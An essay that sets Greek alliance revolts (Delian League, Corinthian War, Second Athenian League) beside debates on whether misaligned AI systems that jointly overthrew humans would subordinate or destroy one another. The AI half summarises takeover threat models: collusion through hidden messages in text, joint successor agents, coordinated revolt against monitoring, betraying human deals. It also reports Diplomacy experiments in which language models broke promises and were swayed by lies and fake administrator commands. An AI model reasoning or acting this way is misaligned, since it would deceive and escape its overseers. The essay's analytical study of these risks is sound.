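In his account of the revolt of Ionia, Thucydides describes several allies preparing to leave in the winter of 413/12 BC, each approaching a patron separately. Envoys from Euboea and Lesbos went to the Spartan king Agis, who was occupying a fort in Attica. Chios and Erythrae went to Sparta with an envoy from the satrap Tissaphernes, who offered to maintain Spartan forces in Asia Minor. Another satrap wanted the Spartan fleet for the Hellespont. The Spartans chose Chios but, sensibly given their experience with Mytilene, first sent a man to check that it had as many ships as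 its envoys claimed.

Chios revolted in the summer of 412, when five Spartan ships arrived. Erythrae, Clazomenae and Miletus soon followed. The Chians then sent thirteen ships to Lesbos to start revolts there, partly, Thucydides says, to have as many cities as possible share the danger. He defends them against the charge of rashness because they had waited until they had many good allies to share the risk and the Athenians themselves admitted that their situation was desperate. The table above lists both as conditions a rebel should look for, but they did not make revolt safe. Athens quickly recovered Mytilene and laid siege to Chios.

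In 412 Athens was weak and its enemies had ships, so the events of that year alone cannot show which mattered more. Earlier revolts help to separate the two.

| Date | Athens' forces | Outside patron | Allies that left |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 454 | Weakened by the defeat in Egypt | Persia, near the Asian coast | Erythrae and Miletus, apparently |
| 446 | Army beaten in Boeotia, fleet intact | Sparta invades Attica, then withdraws | Euboea and Megara |
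| 440 | Strong | A satrap with 700 mercenaries | Samos and Byzantium |
| 428 | Strong at sea despite the plague | Sparta, whose ships come too late | Lesbos, except Methymna |
| 424–423 | Beaten on land, fleet intact | A Spartan army in the north | Several northern cities, but no islands |
| 412–411 | Fleet lost in Sicily | Sparta with ships, Persia with money | Chios, Miletus, Rhodes, Euboea, Byzantium and many others |

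The table supports only tentative conclusions because it covers just six cases and several entries are uncertain. Still, few cities revolted when Athens was weak but they had no committed patron, and Brasidas' army won over cities near its route while the Athenian fleet was still strong. Revolt became widespread only when Athens was weak and the cities had a committed patron. Even then, they joined Sparta one by one instead of forming their own league against Athens. Sparta gave each city a reason to think that others would follow, which the cities had been unable to do for themselves.

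Each city that left made it a little safer for the next to leave. Notari's review also describes Matthew Trundle's argument that allies deserted as the war turned against Athens, less tribute came in, and the financial system that paid for the fleet then collapsed. Athens slowed the desertions by spending an emergency reserve of 1,000 talents on new ships and crews, and it fought on for eight years.

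Even Samos stayed loyal. Fear of the Athenian fleet may be part of the reason, since Athens soon made the island its main naval base. But the democrats also feared the exiled landowners. They had shared out the exiles' land and houses after the rising of 412, as Ostwald notes in an article on Samian politics, and could lose this property as well as their lives if the exiles returned. Athens then granted Samos independence, sure that the democrats would not desert it. The Samians held out even after Athens lost its last fleet in 405 and could no longer compel them, which suggests that they feared the exiles more than they had ever feared Athens. The Spartan commander Lysander blockaded them until they accepted terms. The free men left with one cloak each, and he gave the city and everything in it to the oligarchs they had driven out.

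## Two later alliances: Sparta's after 404 BC and Athens' second league

Samos was one of many cities that Lysander handed over to his friends. The Spartans had gone to war in 431 promising to free the Greeks from Athens, but after winning they took over most of the Athenian empire themselves. Within ten years they were fighting Corinth and Thebes, two of the allies that had helped them win. In 378/7 Athens founded a second league, with written limits on what Athenians could do to its members. That league lasted forty years, though its strongest members left about halfway through.

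### What Sparta did with its victory

In many cities Lysander put ten local oligarchs in power alongside a Spartan governor and garrison. The cities also had to pay tribute, which Diodorus, the only writer to give a total, puts at more than 1,000 talents a year. E. David's *The Influx of Money into Sparta* reports that the historian H. W. Parke found this figure plausible after comparing it with what Sparta must have spent on ships, mercenaries and garrisons. If the figure is right, the Spartans were collecting more than twice what the Athenians had normally collected before 431.

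Sparta also kept the spoils. David estimates them at between 1,500 and 2,000 talents, adding the 1,000 to 1,500 that Lysander had sent ahead with another general to the 470 that Xenophon says Lysander brought home. Xenophon leaves out the earlier shipment, and many historians have taken the 470 for the whole sum. Thebes asked for a tenth of the spoils for Apollo, and one late writer says that Corinth asked for a share too, but neither got anything.

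But Sparta never treated Corinth and Thebes as it treated the islands. David distinguishes the yearly tribute paid by Athens' former subjects outside Asia Minor from the occasional levies that Sparta's older allies paid for particular wars. Sarah Bolmarcich likewise argues that Sparta did not rank its allies equally, so Corinth had a different standing from a weaker city such as Tegea. So the cities that broke with Sparta in 395 were not the ones that paid it most.

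### Nine years of refusals

Corinth and Thebes first resisted Sparta by refusing to join its campaigns. In 403 both refused to march with the Spartans against the Athenian democrats, who had seized Piraeus, the port of Athens. A few years later both stayed out of Sparta's war against Elis, in the western Peloponnese. In 396 neither sent troops when the Spartan king Agesilaus sailed to fight Persia in Asia. The Thebans went further and threw his offerings off the altar as he sacrificed at Aulis, on the Boeotian coast. Perlman (1964), in *The Causes and the Outbreak of the Corinthian War*, regards this as the point when their resistance stopped being passive, because they must have expected Sparta to respond.

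Sparta acted against weaker cities. It demanded that Elis pay arrears for the war against Athens, invaded when the Eleans refused, and took away the smaller towns they controlled. Athens, whose walls and fleet Sparta had just removed, sent troops for that campaign and had earlier sent 300 cavalry for an expedition to Asia. Perlman points out that the restored democracy was glad to be rid of the cavalrymen, who had opposed it. Corinth and Thebes refused to help coerce Elis but did not defend it.

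Refusing did neither of them much harm, and it let each see what the other would do. Athens' allies could not test one another this way, because Athens treated a refusal as a revolt.

### Armies, neighbours and Persian gold

War broke out in 395. In Xenophon's account in *Hellenica*, the Persian satrap Tithraustes could not get Agesilaus out of Asia, so he sent a Rhodian, Timocrates, to Greece with gold worth fifty talents of silver for leading men in Thebes, Corinth and Argos. To start a quarrel, the Theban leaders then persuaded the Locrians, a neighbouring people, to levy money on land that the Phocians also claimed. The Phocians retaliated, Thebes joined in, and Sparta seized the excuse to invade Boeotia. The Corinthians again refused to march. Lysander died attacking the town of Haliartus, and the Spartan army went home.

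Perlman doubts that the gold caused the war. Fifty talents would have paid the crews of ten triremes for one season at a drachma a day, while the Persians had spent perhaps 5,000 talents helping Sparta beat Athens. Nearly all modern scholars think Timocrates came in 396, earlier than Xenophon puts him, and an anonymous historian whose work survives on papyrus from Oxyrhynchus says some Athenian politicians were working against Sparta even before he arrived. Perhaps the money mattered most as a sign that more might follow.

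Corinth and Thebes also had armies, and neighbours who would fight beside them. By Xenophon's figures, their side fielded about 24,000 heavy infantry in 394, including 7,000 from Argos, 6,000 from Athens, 5,000 from Boeotia and 3,000 from Corinth. Sparta and its remaining allies had about 13,500. The Spartans won the battle, but the war went on for another eight years because a beaten army could retreat behind its walls and the Spartans could not besiege four large cities at once. These cities could also join forces by land. With only four main partners, each knew that the coalition might fail without it, so each was less tempted to wait for the others than Athens' allies had been.

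The Thebans made a similar comparison when they asked Athens for help in 395. Their envoys said that Athens' subjects had hidden their hatred "so long as they had no one to whom to revolt" (Carleton Brownson's translation, *Xenophon in Seven Volumes*). They argued that Sparta's empire would fall more easily than Athens' had, because Athens had ruled cities with no ships, whereas the Spartans ruled people who were as well armed as they were and far outnumbered them. The speech needs some caution, since the envoys wanted an ally and Xenophon wrote it. Perlman also notes that their complaints about governors and boards of ten describe Lysander's system, not what the Spartans were doing in 395. Still, the comparison holds up well, because Sparta's island subjects behaved much like Athens'. Rhodes left in 396, when a Persian-funded fleet under the Athenian admiral Conon was nearby. Most of the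 others waited until Conon had destroyed the Spartan fleet off Cnidus in 394, and then drove out their governors.

In 386 the Persian king changed sides and joined Sparta in imposing the King's Peace, which declared the Greek cities outside Asia autonomous. Sparta used the autonomy clause to break up the federation of Boeotian cities that Thebes led, and Corinth rejoined the Spartan alliance. Thebes had resisted Sparta for two decades, but without allies or Persian support it fell in an afternoon in 382, when a Theban faction let Spartan troops into the citadel. A Spartan garrison then held the city for about three years.

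### The decree of Aristoteles

The Thebans expelled the garrison in the winter of 379/8. Soon afterwards the Spartan commander Sphodrias marched on Piraeus by night, failed to reach it, and was acquitted at home. Athens, which already had treaties with Chios, Byzantium and several other cities, declared that Sparta had broken the peace. Early in 377 a citizen named Aristoteles proposed inviting all other Greeks and non-Greeks to join the alliance, unless they were subjects of the Persian king. Attic Inscriptions Online's *Decree inviting states to join the Second Athenian League, 378/7 BC* translates his decree in full. The purpose was to make the Spartans leave the Greeks free and at peace. Aristoteles also included a clause upholding the peace with the king, but somebody later chiselled it out.

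The other promises read like a list of grievances against the first empire.

| What Aristoteles promised | What Athenians had done before | What Athenians did later |
|---|---|---|
| Each ally keeps whatever constitution it wants | Set up governments at Erythrae and Samos | Helped to overthrow the democracy on Corcyra in 361 |
| No garrison and no governor | Stationed both in allied cities | Stationed both on Andros in the 350s |
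| No tribute | Collected it every year | Collected "contributions" |
| Athenians give up all land in allied territory and may not acquire more | Settled citizens on confiscated land; bought estates | Took land on Samos and at Potidaea, which were outside the league |
| The Council may destroy inscriptions at Athens that are unfavourable to an ally | Carved the terms they had imposed on cities | – |
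| Athenians and allies together try anyone who proposes to undo the decree | Tried the allies' serious cases in Athenian courts | Heard appeals from Ceos after a revolt there |

Aristoteles included penalties for breaking the promises. If an Athenian bought a house in an allied city, or accepted one as security for a loan, anyone from the allies could report him to their representatives, who would sell the house, give half the price to the informer and keep the rest for the allies. An Athenian who proposed repealing any of the promises would lose his property and his citizen rights, and might face death or exile, with no burial in Attica or in allied land.

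The allies' representatives sat in a council at Athens that had no Athenian members. Diodorus says that each city had one vote, however small. In the first League, the allies had only a joint assembly with the Athenians. The new council could pass resolutions that Athens had not drafted, but it could not force Athens to obey them. Aristoteles' decree also did not specify how long the alliance would last, what the members would contribute or whether they could leave.

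Many cities accepted, including some with reason to distrust Athens. The list of members includes Carystus, which Athens had forced into the first League in the 470s, as well as Thasos, Chalcis, Eretria and Hestiaea. Attic Inscriptions Online's *Decree admitting Corcyra, Akarnania and Kephallenia to the Second Athenian League* records that envoys from those three places came to Athens in 375/4 and that the Council brought them before the Assembly with a favourable recommendation. Other cities had less freedom to choose. Baron (2006), in *The Aristoteles Decree and the Expansion of the Second Athenian League*, links the names on the left side of the stone to campaigns that ancient writers describe, so some cities probably decided to join with an Athenian fleet nearby. One name on the stone was erased. It might have been a member that left, but Baron thinks it was the Parians, whom the mason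 had already listed on the front.

### Contributions, garrisons and settlers

The historian Theopompus said that the politician Callistratus called the league's payments *syntaxeis*, "contributions", because the Greeks hated the old name, *phoros*. Plutarch, in his life of Solon, treated this as a typical Athenian euphemism, like calling a garrison a "guard". But the change went beyond the name, because the allies' council had a say in the contributions and the sums were small. Two Athenian orators of the next generation give figures of 60 talents a year and 45 talents. Sixty talents would have paid the crews of twelve triremes for a season at a drachma a day per man. Both figures date from after the revolt of the 350s, and nobody knows the earlier total, but Athenian generals were already short of pay for their crews in the 370s.

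Athens therefore never got enough silver from these allies to pay for a fleet that could control them, as it had in the first League. Chios, Rhodes and Byzantium kept building their own ships.

The league also outlived its purpose of resisting Sparta. In 371 the Thebans crushed the Spartan army at Leuctra, and within two years Thebes had left the league and Athens had allied with Sparta against it. Almost all the other members stayed without being besieged as Naxos had been, though Athens did put down a revolt on Ceos in the late 360s.

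In 365 the Athenian general Timotheus captured Samos from a Persian garrison after a ten-month siege. The Athenians expelled the Samians, whose democrats had been their last loyal allies in 405, and settled citizens on their land. Samos had never joined the league, so this broke no promise, but an Athenian named Cydias saw how it would look to other Greeks. Aristotle reports that he told the Assembly to imagine the Greeks standing around them in a circle, watching how they voted.

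### The revolt of 357–355

In 357 Chios, Rhodes and Byzantium revolted together, joined by the island of Cos. Demosthenes, speaking a few years later, said they had accused Athens of plotting against them, and he blamed Mausolus, who governed Caria for the Persian king, for inciting them. Diodorus gives the rebels 100 ships against 120 Athenian ones. The rebels beat the Athenians off Chios, where the experienced commander Chabrias died, and again at Embata on the Asian coast. Chares, the Athenian general in charge, then ran out of money and hired out his force to a satrap in revolt against the king. The king complained, a rumour spread that he would send 300 ships to help the rebels, and in 355 Athens made peace and accepted the rebels' independence.

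Unlike in 440, the islands with fleets were on the same side from the start, and each could see that the others had committed. Leaving did not make all of them independent, since Rhodes soon had an oligarchy that answered to Mausolus' family. The smaller members stayed in the league, which now had little influence, until Philip II of Macedon defeated Athens and Thebes in 338 and dissolved it.

### Did it become an empire too?

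Jack Cargill argued in *The Second Athenian League* (1981) that the league did not become an empire. He counted as members only the cities named on Aristoteles' stone, and held that Athens broadly kept its word to them. In his view, the worst cases, Samos and Potidaea, were places to which Athens had promised nothing. He attributed the revolt more to Mausolus and the ambitions of Rhodes, Chios and Byzantium than to Athenian oppression.

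Other historians find this too legalistic. Hamilton (1980), in *Isocrates, IG ii2 43, Greek Propaganda and Imperialism*, writes that the league soon led to a revival of Athenian imperialism, and Ernst Badian thought the Athenians never stopped wanting their old empire back. Ceos and Andros were both listed on the stone. The alliance forbade garrisons, but the Athenians kept one on Andros and paid for it with members' contributions.

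Cargill's supporters can answer that the garrison dates from the revolt, when Andros was in real danger, and that the decree about its pay cites resolutions of the allies' council. That is a fair reply about Andros but a weaker one about Ceos, where some islanders had clearly wanted to leave and Athens did not let them. Overall, Cargill seems right that members of the second league suffered far less than members of the first. But the cities that revolted were judging what Athens might do next, and its conduct at Samos was better evidence of that than the league's inscribed charter.

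### What the comparison can show

| City | Its own forces | Partners | Outside patron | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samos, 440 | About 50 warships | Byzantium | A satrap with 700 mercenaries | Athens subdued it |
| Elis, about 400 | A citizen army | Little help | None | Sparta took its smaller towns |
| Corinth and Thebes, 395 | Large citizen armies | Each other, Argos, Athens | Persia, with money and a fleet | Fought on until Persia changed sides |
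| Thebes, 382 | An army without the other Boeotians | None | None | Spartan garrison for three years |
| Chios, Rhodes and Byzantium, 357 | Most of a fleet of 100 ships | Each other and Cos | Mausolus and the threat of a Persian fleet | Athens let them go |

In these five cases, cities with forces, partners and a committed patron broke away, at least for a time, while cities with only forces did not. The cases don't show which of the three mattered most, because they tend to occur together. A city with an army could find partners more easily, and Persia had no reason to pay cities that could not fight.

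The cases are also not independent. The same few cities recur, Persia supported every successful exit, and people learned from one case to the next. Aristoteles, for example, wrote his decree for allies who remembered the first empire. The comparison cannot show whether Athens treated its allies in the second league better after 377 because it had promised to or because it could no longer afford a fleet large enough to coerce them.

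Walt's *The Predatory Hegemon* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article about the United States under Donald Trump, lists Athens' empire as an example of a leading state that extracts concessions from its own allies. Walt argues that such states drive their allies to depend on them less and to deal with their rivals. He acknowledges that weak states tolerate this treatment while they need the leader's protection or market, and most of Athens' first allies tolerated it until 412 BC.

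## Would the strongest of several misaligned AI systems subordinate the others?

People who worry about advanced AI often ask whether several misaligned systems, which pursue goals their makers and users did not intend and would reject, might combine against humans. The Delian League raises the further question of what those systems would do to one another afterwards. If they took power together, they would be in a position like that of the Greeks after the Eurymedon, with a beaten enemy and one ally stronger than the rest.

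The argument for expecting an Athenian outcome is that systems with different goals would ally against humans, who can switch them off, retrain them and keep resources from them. After defeating the humans, the strongest system would gain more by ruling its partners than by parting from them, because a partner that leaves takes its resources with it and may become a rival.

The Greek evidence is relevant only to how allies treat each other after they win. Judging whether AI systems would ally, and whether they would win, requires other arguments.

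### Whether the systems would ally

In December 2023 Thane Ruthenis posted *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the work people do.) The post responds to a proposal for controlling AI systems more capable than their makers. The reasoning behind the proposal is that systems misaligned with humans are probably misaligned with each other too, so people could have them watch one another and reward any that reported a plot.

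Ruthenis gives three technical reasons why this might fail. Very capable systems would come to reason in similar ways, so each could predict the others' decisions by working out its own, and they could conspire without communicating. They might also learn to specify their values exactly, build a joint successor whose values are a weighted sum of theirs, and give it all their resources. Humans could not take part because they cannot yet specify their own values or check whether an agent has them. Finally, the systems could use ordinary text or code to hide messages that only another very capable system would notice.

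Ruthenis thinks these arguments are plausible but unnecessary. Powerful parties often hate each other and still exploit the weak together, because they negotiate with each other faster and more often than with the weak. Ruthenis imagines a tribesman who tries to play two colonial powers off against each other. Both see through him, and each gets a better offer from the other than the tribesman could make.

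Colonial history supports this only in part. Britain and France fought each other repeatedly in North America, and both had native allies. One reader of *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argued that some systems would be partly aligned, and that these would form the natural alliance, gathering around the human values they shared as the Allies gathered around democracy in the Second World War. On this view, misaligned systems would combine only in response, like the Axis powers, which would almost certainly have fought each other if they had won. This is a good objection if some systems are partly aligned, but Ruthenis was discussing a case in which nobody had managed to align any.

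The systems may also have reason not to fight. The philosopher Simon Goldstein notes in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that most conflicts do not end in war. Fighting destroys some of what the parties are fighting over, so both would do better to agree on a division that reflects their chances of winning. War comes when they disagree about those chances, or when neither can trust the other to keep the bargain. Goldstein thinks both problems would be severe between AI systems and humans, because AI capabilities are hard for people to measure and can grow suddenly. Rapid growth would also make bargains among the AI systems hard to keep.

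*How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2023), describes how AI systems could act together without a treaty. He imagines a world in which AI systems run most factories, write most code and monitor one another. If one system misbehaves, the others oppose or report it, so trying to take over makes sense for a system only if it expects the others to try too. As before a revolt or a coup, there are two stable situations: either every system behaves because the others would crush it, or none is deterred because each expects the others to join in. A war or another shock could tip the first into the second, and each system that broke away would make it safer for the next to do so, as happened among Athens' allies in 412 BC. Christiano called his conclusions speculative and put their probability in the tens of per cent.

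If systems took over in this way, they would do so without having agreed on anything, whereas the Delian League's members had accepted an oath, an assessment of their contributions and a treasury.

### Three systems and their spoils

Suppose three AI systems have strengths of 5, 3 and 2, and humans have a strength of 8. (The numbers are invented.) The two strongest systems together only match the humans, so it takes all three to win. Once the humans have lost, the strongest system can defeat either of its partners separately, but the two together match it.

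Now suppose that during the campaign each weaker system hands one unit of strength, such as computing power, to the strongest, which is directing the fighting. The alliance still has 10 units against the humans, but the balance between the strongest system and the other two combined has gone from 5 against 5 to 7 against 3. Neither weaker system lost much by handing over one unit, since neither could have beaten the strongest alone anyway, just as no single ally of Athens lost much by paying silver instead of sending ships.

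The alliance also has spoils to divide. The table compares the strongest system's strength with the combined strength of the other two, assuming the victors take all 8 units from the humans.

| Division of the 8 units | Nobody handed anything over | Each partner handed over one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Before any division | 5 against 5 | 7 against 3 |
| Equal shares | 7.7 against 10.3 | 9.7 against 8.3 |
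| Shares in proportion to strength | 9 against 9 | 12.6 against 5.4 |
| The strongest keeps everything | 13 against 5 | 15 against 3 |

Equal shares leave the partners safely ahead if they have kept their own strength, but leave the strongest system ahead if each partner has handed over a unit. Proportional shares turn a lead that came from temporary help into a larger, permanent one, even though they sound fair. The bottom row roughly matches what Sparta did with the spoils of 404 BC. Corinth and Thebes could still resist because they had kept their own armies.

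The model is crude because it represents each system's strength as one number and adds those numbers together, although two systems that cannot work together would be weaker than the sum.

### The Athenian conditions applied to AI

Athens was much stronger than any one ally, and the allies paid for its fleet. It punished them one or a few at a time, and most had no outside power committed to protecting them. Athens had also put itself in a position where letting them go would be dangerous. Some of these conditions apply to AI systems much more closely than others do.

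People disagree about how large an advantage would be decisive. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario that in one version ends with misaligned systems in control. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied that defences could be better than the scenario assumed. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the reply in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* and suggested that systems that were behind probably could not overcome a six-month lead. Tom Davidson, who also writes about AI risk, answered that new physical infrastructure takes years to build, so a six-month gap seemed manageable.

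Whether an AI system's strength comes mainly from software or from physical industry would matter as much to the weaker members of a victorious alliance as to aligned systems trying to hold off misaligned ones. If it comes mainly from software, a short lead might let one system dominate, but if it comes mainly from factories, power stations and machines, the others would have time to react.

Which AI system is strongest might also change quickly. Athens had the largest fleet in the Aegean for most of seventy years, but an AI system that is behind this year could be ahead next year. A leader that expects its partners to overtake it has a reason to subdue them while it can. This is a version of Goldstein's problem of shifting power.

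AI systems would not hand resources to the leader for the reason Thucydides gives, because they would not get tired of campaigning or want to go home. They might still do it because the leader used the resources best. If the strongest system gets twice as much out of a unit of computing power as a weaker one does, each transfer helps the war against the humans and looks sensible by itself.

But AI systems could also do the arithmetic in the table, so carelessness is a poor explanation. They would also lose less than the Greeks did by handing over their means of war. A Greek city that stopped sending ships lost its trained crews within a few years, whereas an AI system that gave up its machines could keep a stored copy of itself and regain its old skills as soon as it found other machines to run on.

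Athens could punish its allies separately because they did not combine. Ruthenis expects misaligned AI systems to ally because they can predict each other, build joint agents and exchange hidden messages, but the weaker systems could use the same abilities against the strongest. If coordination is easy enough for the alliance to form this way, its leader cannot punish the members separately. The leader could do so if coordination were hard, but then the alliance may never form.

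The strongest AI system could therefore subordinate the others only if they all coordinated well enough to beat humans but too poorly to resist it afterwards. The Greeks were in that position, since the Ionians could agree to follow Athens against Persia but the allies could not agree to resist Athens. AI systems could end up in the same position, particularly if they took over by the route Christiano describes, because joining a general revolt takes much less coordination than defending a common interest for years. Still, these circumstances are narrower than the analogy alone suggests.

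Humans might be the outside patron that a weaker system needs. In the model, humans who kept 3 of their 8 units could raise the weaker side from 5 to 8, against the strongest system's 5. If each partner had already handed the strongest system a unit, human help would bring the weaker side to 6 against 7. The weaker systems would therefore have a reason to stop before humans were completely beaten, and the strongest would have a reason to keep going until they were. Other possible patrons include systems in a country that stayed out of the war and systems built later.

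Freeing a subordinate looks more dangerous for an AI ruler than it was for Athens. A freed Greek city stayed about the same size, so it became a serious threat mainly by joining Sparta. A freed AI system could copy itself onto more machines and improve its own methods, so it might become a rival without a patron. Pericles' warning that it was unsafe to let go of the empire would apply to an AI ruler from the first day. But the ruler may also find such a system too dangerous to keep.

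### Partners who see it coming

The Ionians who asked Athens to lead them in 478 BC had no earlier example of such a league to learn from, but AI systems trained on human writing would know that Athens came to rule its allies. They might refuse to join an alliance whose strongest member could rule them, or join but refuse to hand anything over.

Whether a weaker system should refuse to join the strongest one depends on its alternatives. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it values a free share of the victory at 10, staying under human control at 4, life under the strongest system at 3, and being destroyed at 0. If victory is certain and the worst it expects is to be ruled by the strongest system, it should join as long as its chance of remaining free is above one in seven. If it expects to be destroyed unless it remains free, that chance must be above two in five. A leader that seems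 likely to tax its partners could therefore recruit them more easily than one that seems likely to destroy them, which gives a leader that plans to destroy them a strong reason to hide it.

A weaker system could also side with humans. GideonF, commenting on Kokotajlo's post, suggested that one misaligned system might offer to defeat two others for the humans in return for, say, 80 per cent of all future resources, which is more than it would get from a three-way split. The Athenian precedent strengthens this argument, because a system that expects its allies to subordinate it cannot count on getting even a third.

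Ruthenis replied that humans could neither verify nor enforce a deal with a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person. The reply argued that the system would betray humans once they were no longer useful and would have rigged any tool for checking its promises. This is a good reason for humans to distrust the offer, but it gives little reason to think the AI alliance would hold together, since a system that plans to cheat the humans later still has a reason to betray its partners now.

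Davidson asked in the same discussion, "Why do they collude with each other rather than with some human group?" A single faction that changed sides could inform on all the others, as Methymna informed on Mytilene. Lukas Finnveden, another writer on AI risk, favoured offering deals to AI systems but doubted that this would reliably prevent a takeover. He thought humans were unlikely to credibly offer them a large share of all future resources. He also thought that once the systems passed some level of ability, people could not judge which one was telling the truth about the others.

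Davidson answered that the offer might not need to be large if a system had little use for resources beyond a certain amount, and that a few people could fund it without asking everyone else. He added that the evidence of a plot might be plain enough for anyone to understand, for example if a system had tried to copy itself out of its owner's control. But he accepted that AI systems would eventually become competent enough to pursue useful deals, while humans might well not. Finnveden put the chance that humans would make large offers below half, even if such offers would prevent a takeover.

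These replies show that humans may fail to buy off a defector, but not that the systems would trust one another. A system that doubts both sides may wait, and if enough systems wait, humans stay in charge by default. Christiano's first stable situation works this way.

### A leader with no use for partners

Athens needed its allies alive because the silver they paid came from their farms, mines and harbours. After killing or enslaving the Melians, it had to send 500 of its own people to settle the island, and it could not have done that everywhere. An AI system could take a partner's machines and run copies of itself on them, so it might not need to keep the partner.

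Suppose the two weaker systems' machines produce 3 units of value a year. If the strongest system rules them, it takes half and uses 0.5 to watch them, so it gains 1 unit a year. If it destroys them and runs its own copies on the machines, it gains all 3 units a year but loses 4 units once in the fight.

| Years since the victory | Total gain from ruling | Total gain from replacing |
|---|---|---|
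| 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 26 |

After the second year, replacing the partners is always better than ruling them, and the losses from the war would matter little to a system that plans for centuries. Ruling is better only if the partners can do something the copies cannot, or if fighting them would do far more damage. If the copies produced only 1 unit a year, for instance, replacement would never make up for the losses from the war.

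The biggest difference between the two cases seems to be that Athenians were scarce, whereas copies of an AI system would be limited mainly by the machines available. Athens could therefore subordinate its allies without wanting to replace them, but an AI system could gain machines for more copies of itself by destroying a partner.

Subordination is more plausible among systems that are closer to people in ability. Goldstein considers only AI systems of roughly human-level power and describes how they might form a government. They could begin by going on strike at the companies that employ them, pool money for research, and then pay for a police force to protect them from hostile people and rogue AI systems. That government might then tax other AI systems, "backed with the threat of force". Similarly, in Kierstead's view, the League's members accepted coercion because they valued security.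 But in Goldstein's account a collective holds the power, which need not pass to its strongest member. In the League, power did pass to Athens, partly because Athenians held the treasury and commanded the fleet from the beginning.

### Bargaining power that outlasts the victory

The systems might also arrange things so that none of them could rule the others. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, Davidson argued that AI systems planning a takeover would have trouble trusting each other, because lying and lawbreaking would be part of the plan. He compared them to revolutionaries, who often turn on each other once they have overthrown the law. Finnveden replied that the systems would not depend on promises, and that he expected them to set things up so that "they all have some bargaining power after the take-over". He added that if someone showed that this would be very difficult, he would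 think a coordinated takeover meaningfully less likely.

Davidson noted that humans could offer AI systems bargaining power too, and back it with legal institutions. Finnveden thought that a few people acting alone would find this hard, and that it would probably take a government. Later governments could cancel legal rights, and private citizens could hardly give an AI system weapons to enforce a deal.

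Finnveden's proposal is the strongest alternative to the Athenian outcome, because it would solve the problem that the League did not. If Blackman is right that the allies together may have owed more ships than Athens, the League began with something like a balance of power. That balance disappeared because the allies could trade away their ships one city at a time. The decree of Aristoteles later tried to limit Athens with written promises, a method Finnveden expects AI systems to avoid. For a balance to last among AI systems, the weaker ones would need a kind of power that they could not trade away and the strongest could not seize piece by piece.

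The partners might deter the strongest system by threatening to do damage. Suppose the partners in the example could wreck 4 more units of its property if it attacked them. It would then lose 8 units by replacing them instead of 4, and ruling would be the better choice for four years instead of two. A patient system would still attack. The threat would work indefinitely only if the damage were permanent, for example if the partners could ruin something the copies would need every year.

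The joint successor that Ruthenis describes would go further, leaving no separate partners to rule. The systems would hand everything to one new agent that served a mixture of their goals. Consensus-1, which ends up controlling the world in *AI 2027*, is similar. Ruthenis concedes that any participant might sabotage the new agent to favour its own values, but expects very capable systems to handle the problem, since humans sometimes make treaties, and thinks cryptography might help. In the League, the Athenians chose the treasurers, so they effectively kept control of the members' common fund. Whoever builds the successor would have a similar opportunity to control it.

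The weights in the mixture would also matter. If they were proportional to strength, the three systems in the model would get 50, 30 and 20 per cent. If the systems merged after the two weaker ones had each handed a unit to the strongest, they would get 70, 20 and 10 per cent, and the smallest would have permanently lost half its influence. A merger is neither dissolution nor subordination in the Athenian sense, but for a partner that joined late or weak, it might differ little from subordination.

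### Promises and betrayal in Diplomacy

No experiment has had misaligned AI systems divide the gains from a victory over humans. But researchers have had language models play games in which players need allies and may betray them. One is Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players command the European powers of the early twentieth century. The players negotiate freely, then reveal their orders simultaneously, and they can break their promises. A player wins by holding more than half of the "supply centres" on the map, which usually means taking some from former allies.

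In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had each model they ranked play France in 20 games of Diplomacy against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. They also tracked the promises of four models over eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises, and another checked them against the next set of orders. The average rate of broken promises ranged from 35.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2 per cent for Kimi K2. The rate depended heavily on the kind of promise, as the table shows in rounded figures.

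| Model | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To attack together | To support a partner's units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Kimi K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |
| Mistral-Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |

The models mostly kept promises to leave others alone and mostly broke promises to help them. Duffy and colleagues read this as strategy, since helping restricts a player's actions more than staying away does. Some of the broken promises may have been errors, because the researchers counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and between 6 and 14 per cent of the models' orders were invalid. The models had particular trouble with support orders. The judging was also rough. When three GPT-4o judges were compared on 50 messages, they agreed 84 per cent of the time, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance.

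The result closest to the Athenian question is that every model except Claude Opus 4 rated its relations with the other powers much lower as it gained supply centres. Dominant players came to see everyone else as an enemy. This looks like the Athenians in Pericles' speech, but the rules of Diplomacy guarantee such hostility, because a player near victory has six opponents who must stop it.

OpenAI's o3 behaved somewhat differently, building a large army while keeping good relations with the others. When Duffy and colleagues removed the negotiations, o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points on their scoring scale. With negotiations, its lead was 0.65 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3's friendships made it reluctant to take its allies' territory. If so, a strong player sometimes settled for leading the others without conquering them, though one comparison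 between two models is weak evidence.

Another experiment suggests that a strong system might not need force. Duffy and colleagues set up a position in which every other power was hostile to Turkey, and told the model playing Turkey to improve relations within one round of negotiations. Mistral-Small played all the other powers. They tried six methods, 20 times each. Lies won over a power 11 per cent of the time, and a fake administrator's command to obey Turkey worked 31 per cent of the time. Athens had to besiege Naxos, but a system that could take over a partner's decisions with a message would not need a siege. However, Mistral-Small is a small model, so it is likely to be easier to fool than the systems in these scenarios.

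Prompts that urged constant attack raised Devstral-Small's wins as France from three games in ten to nine. A model's aggression in a game may therefore reflect its prompt as much as any goal of its own.

### Smaller games with more lopsided power

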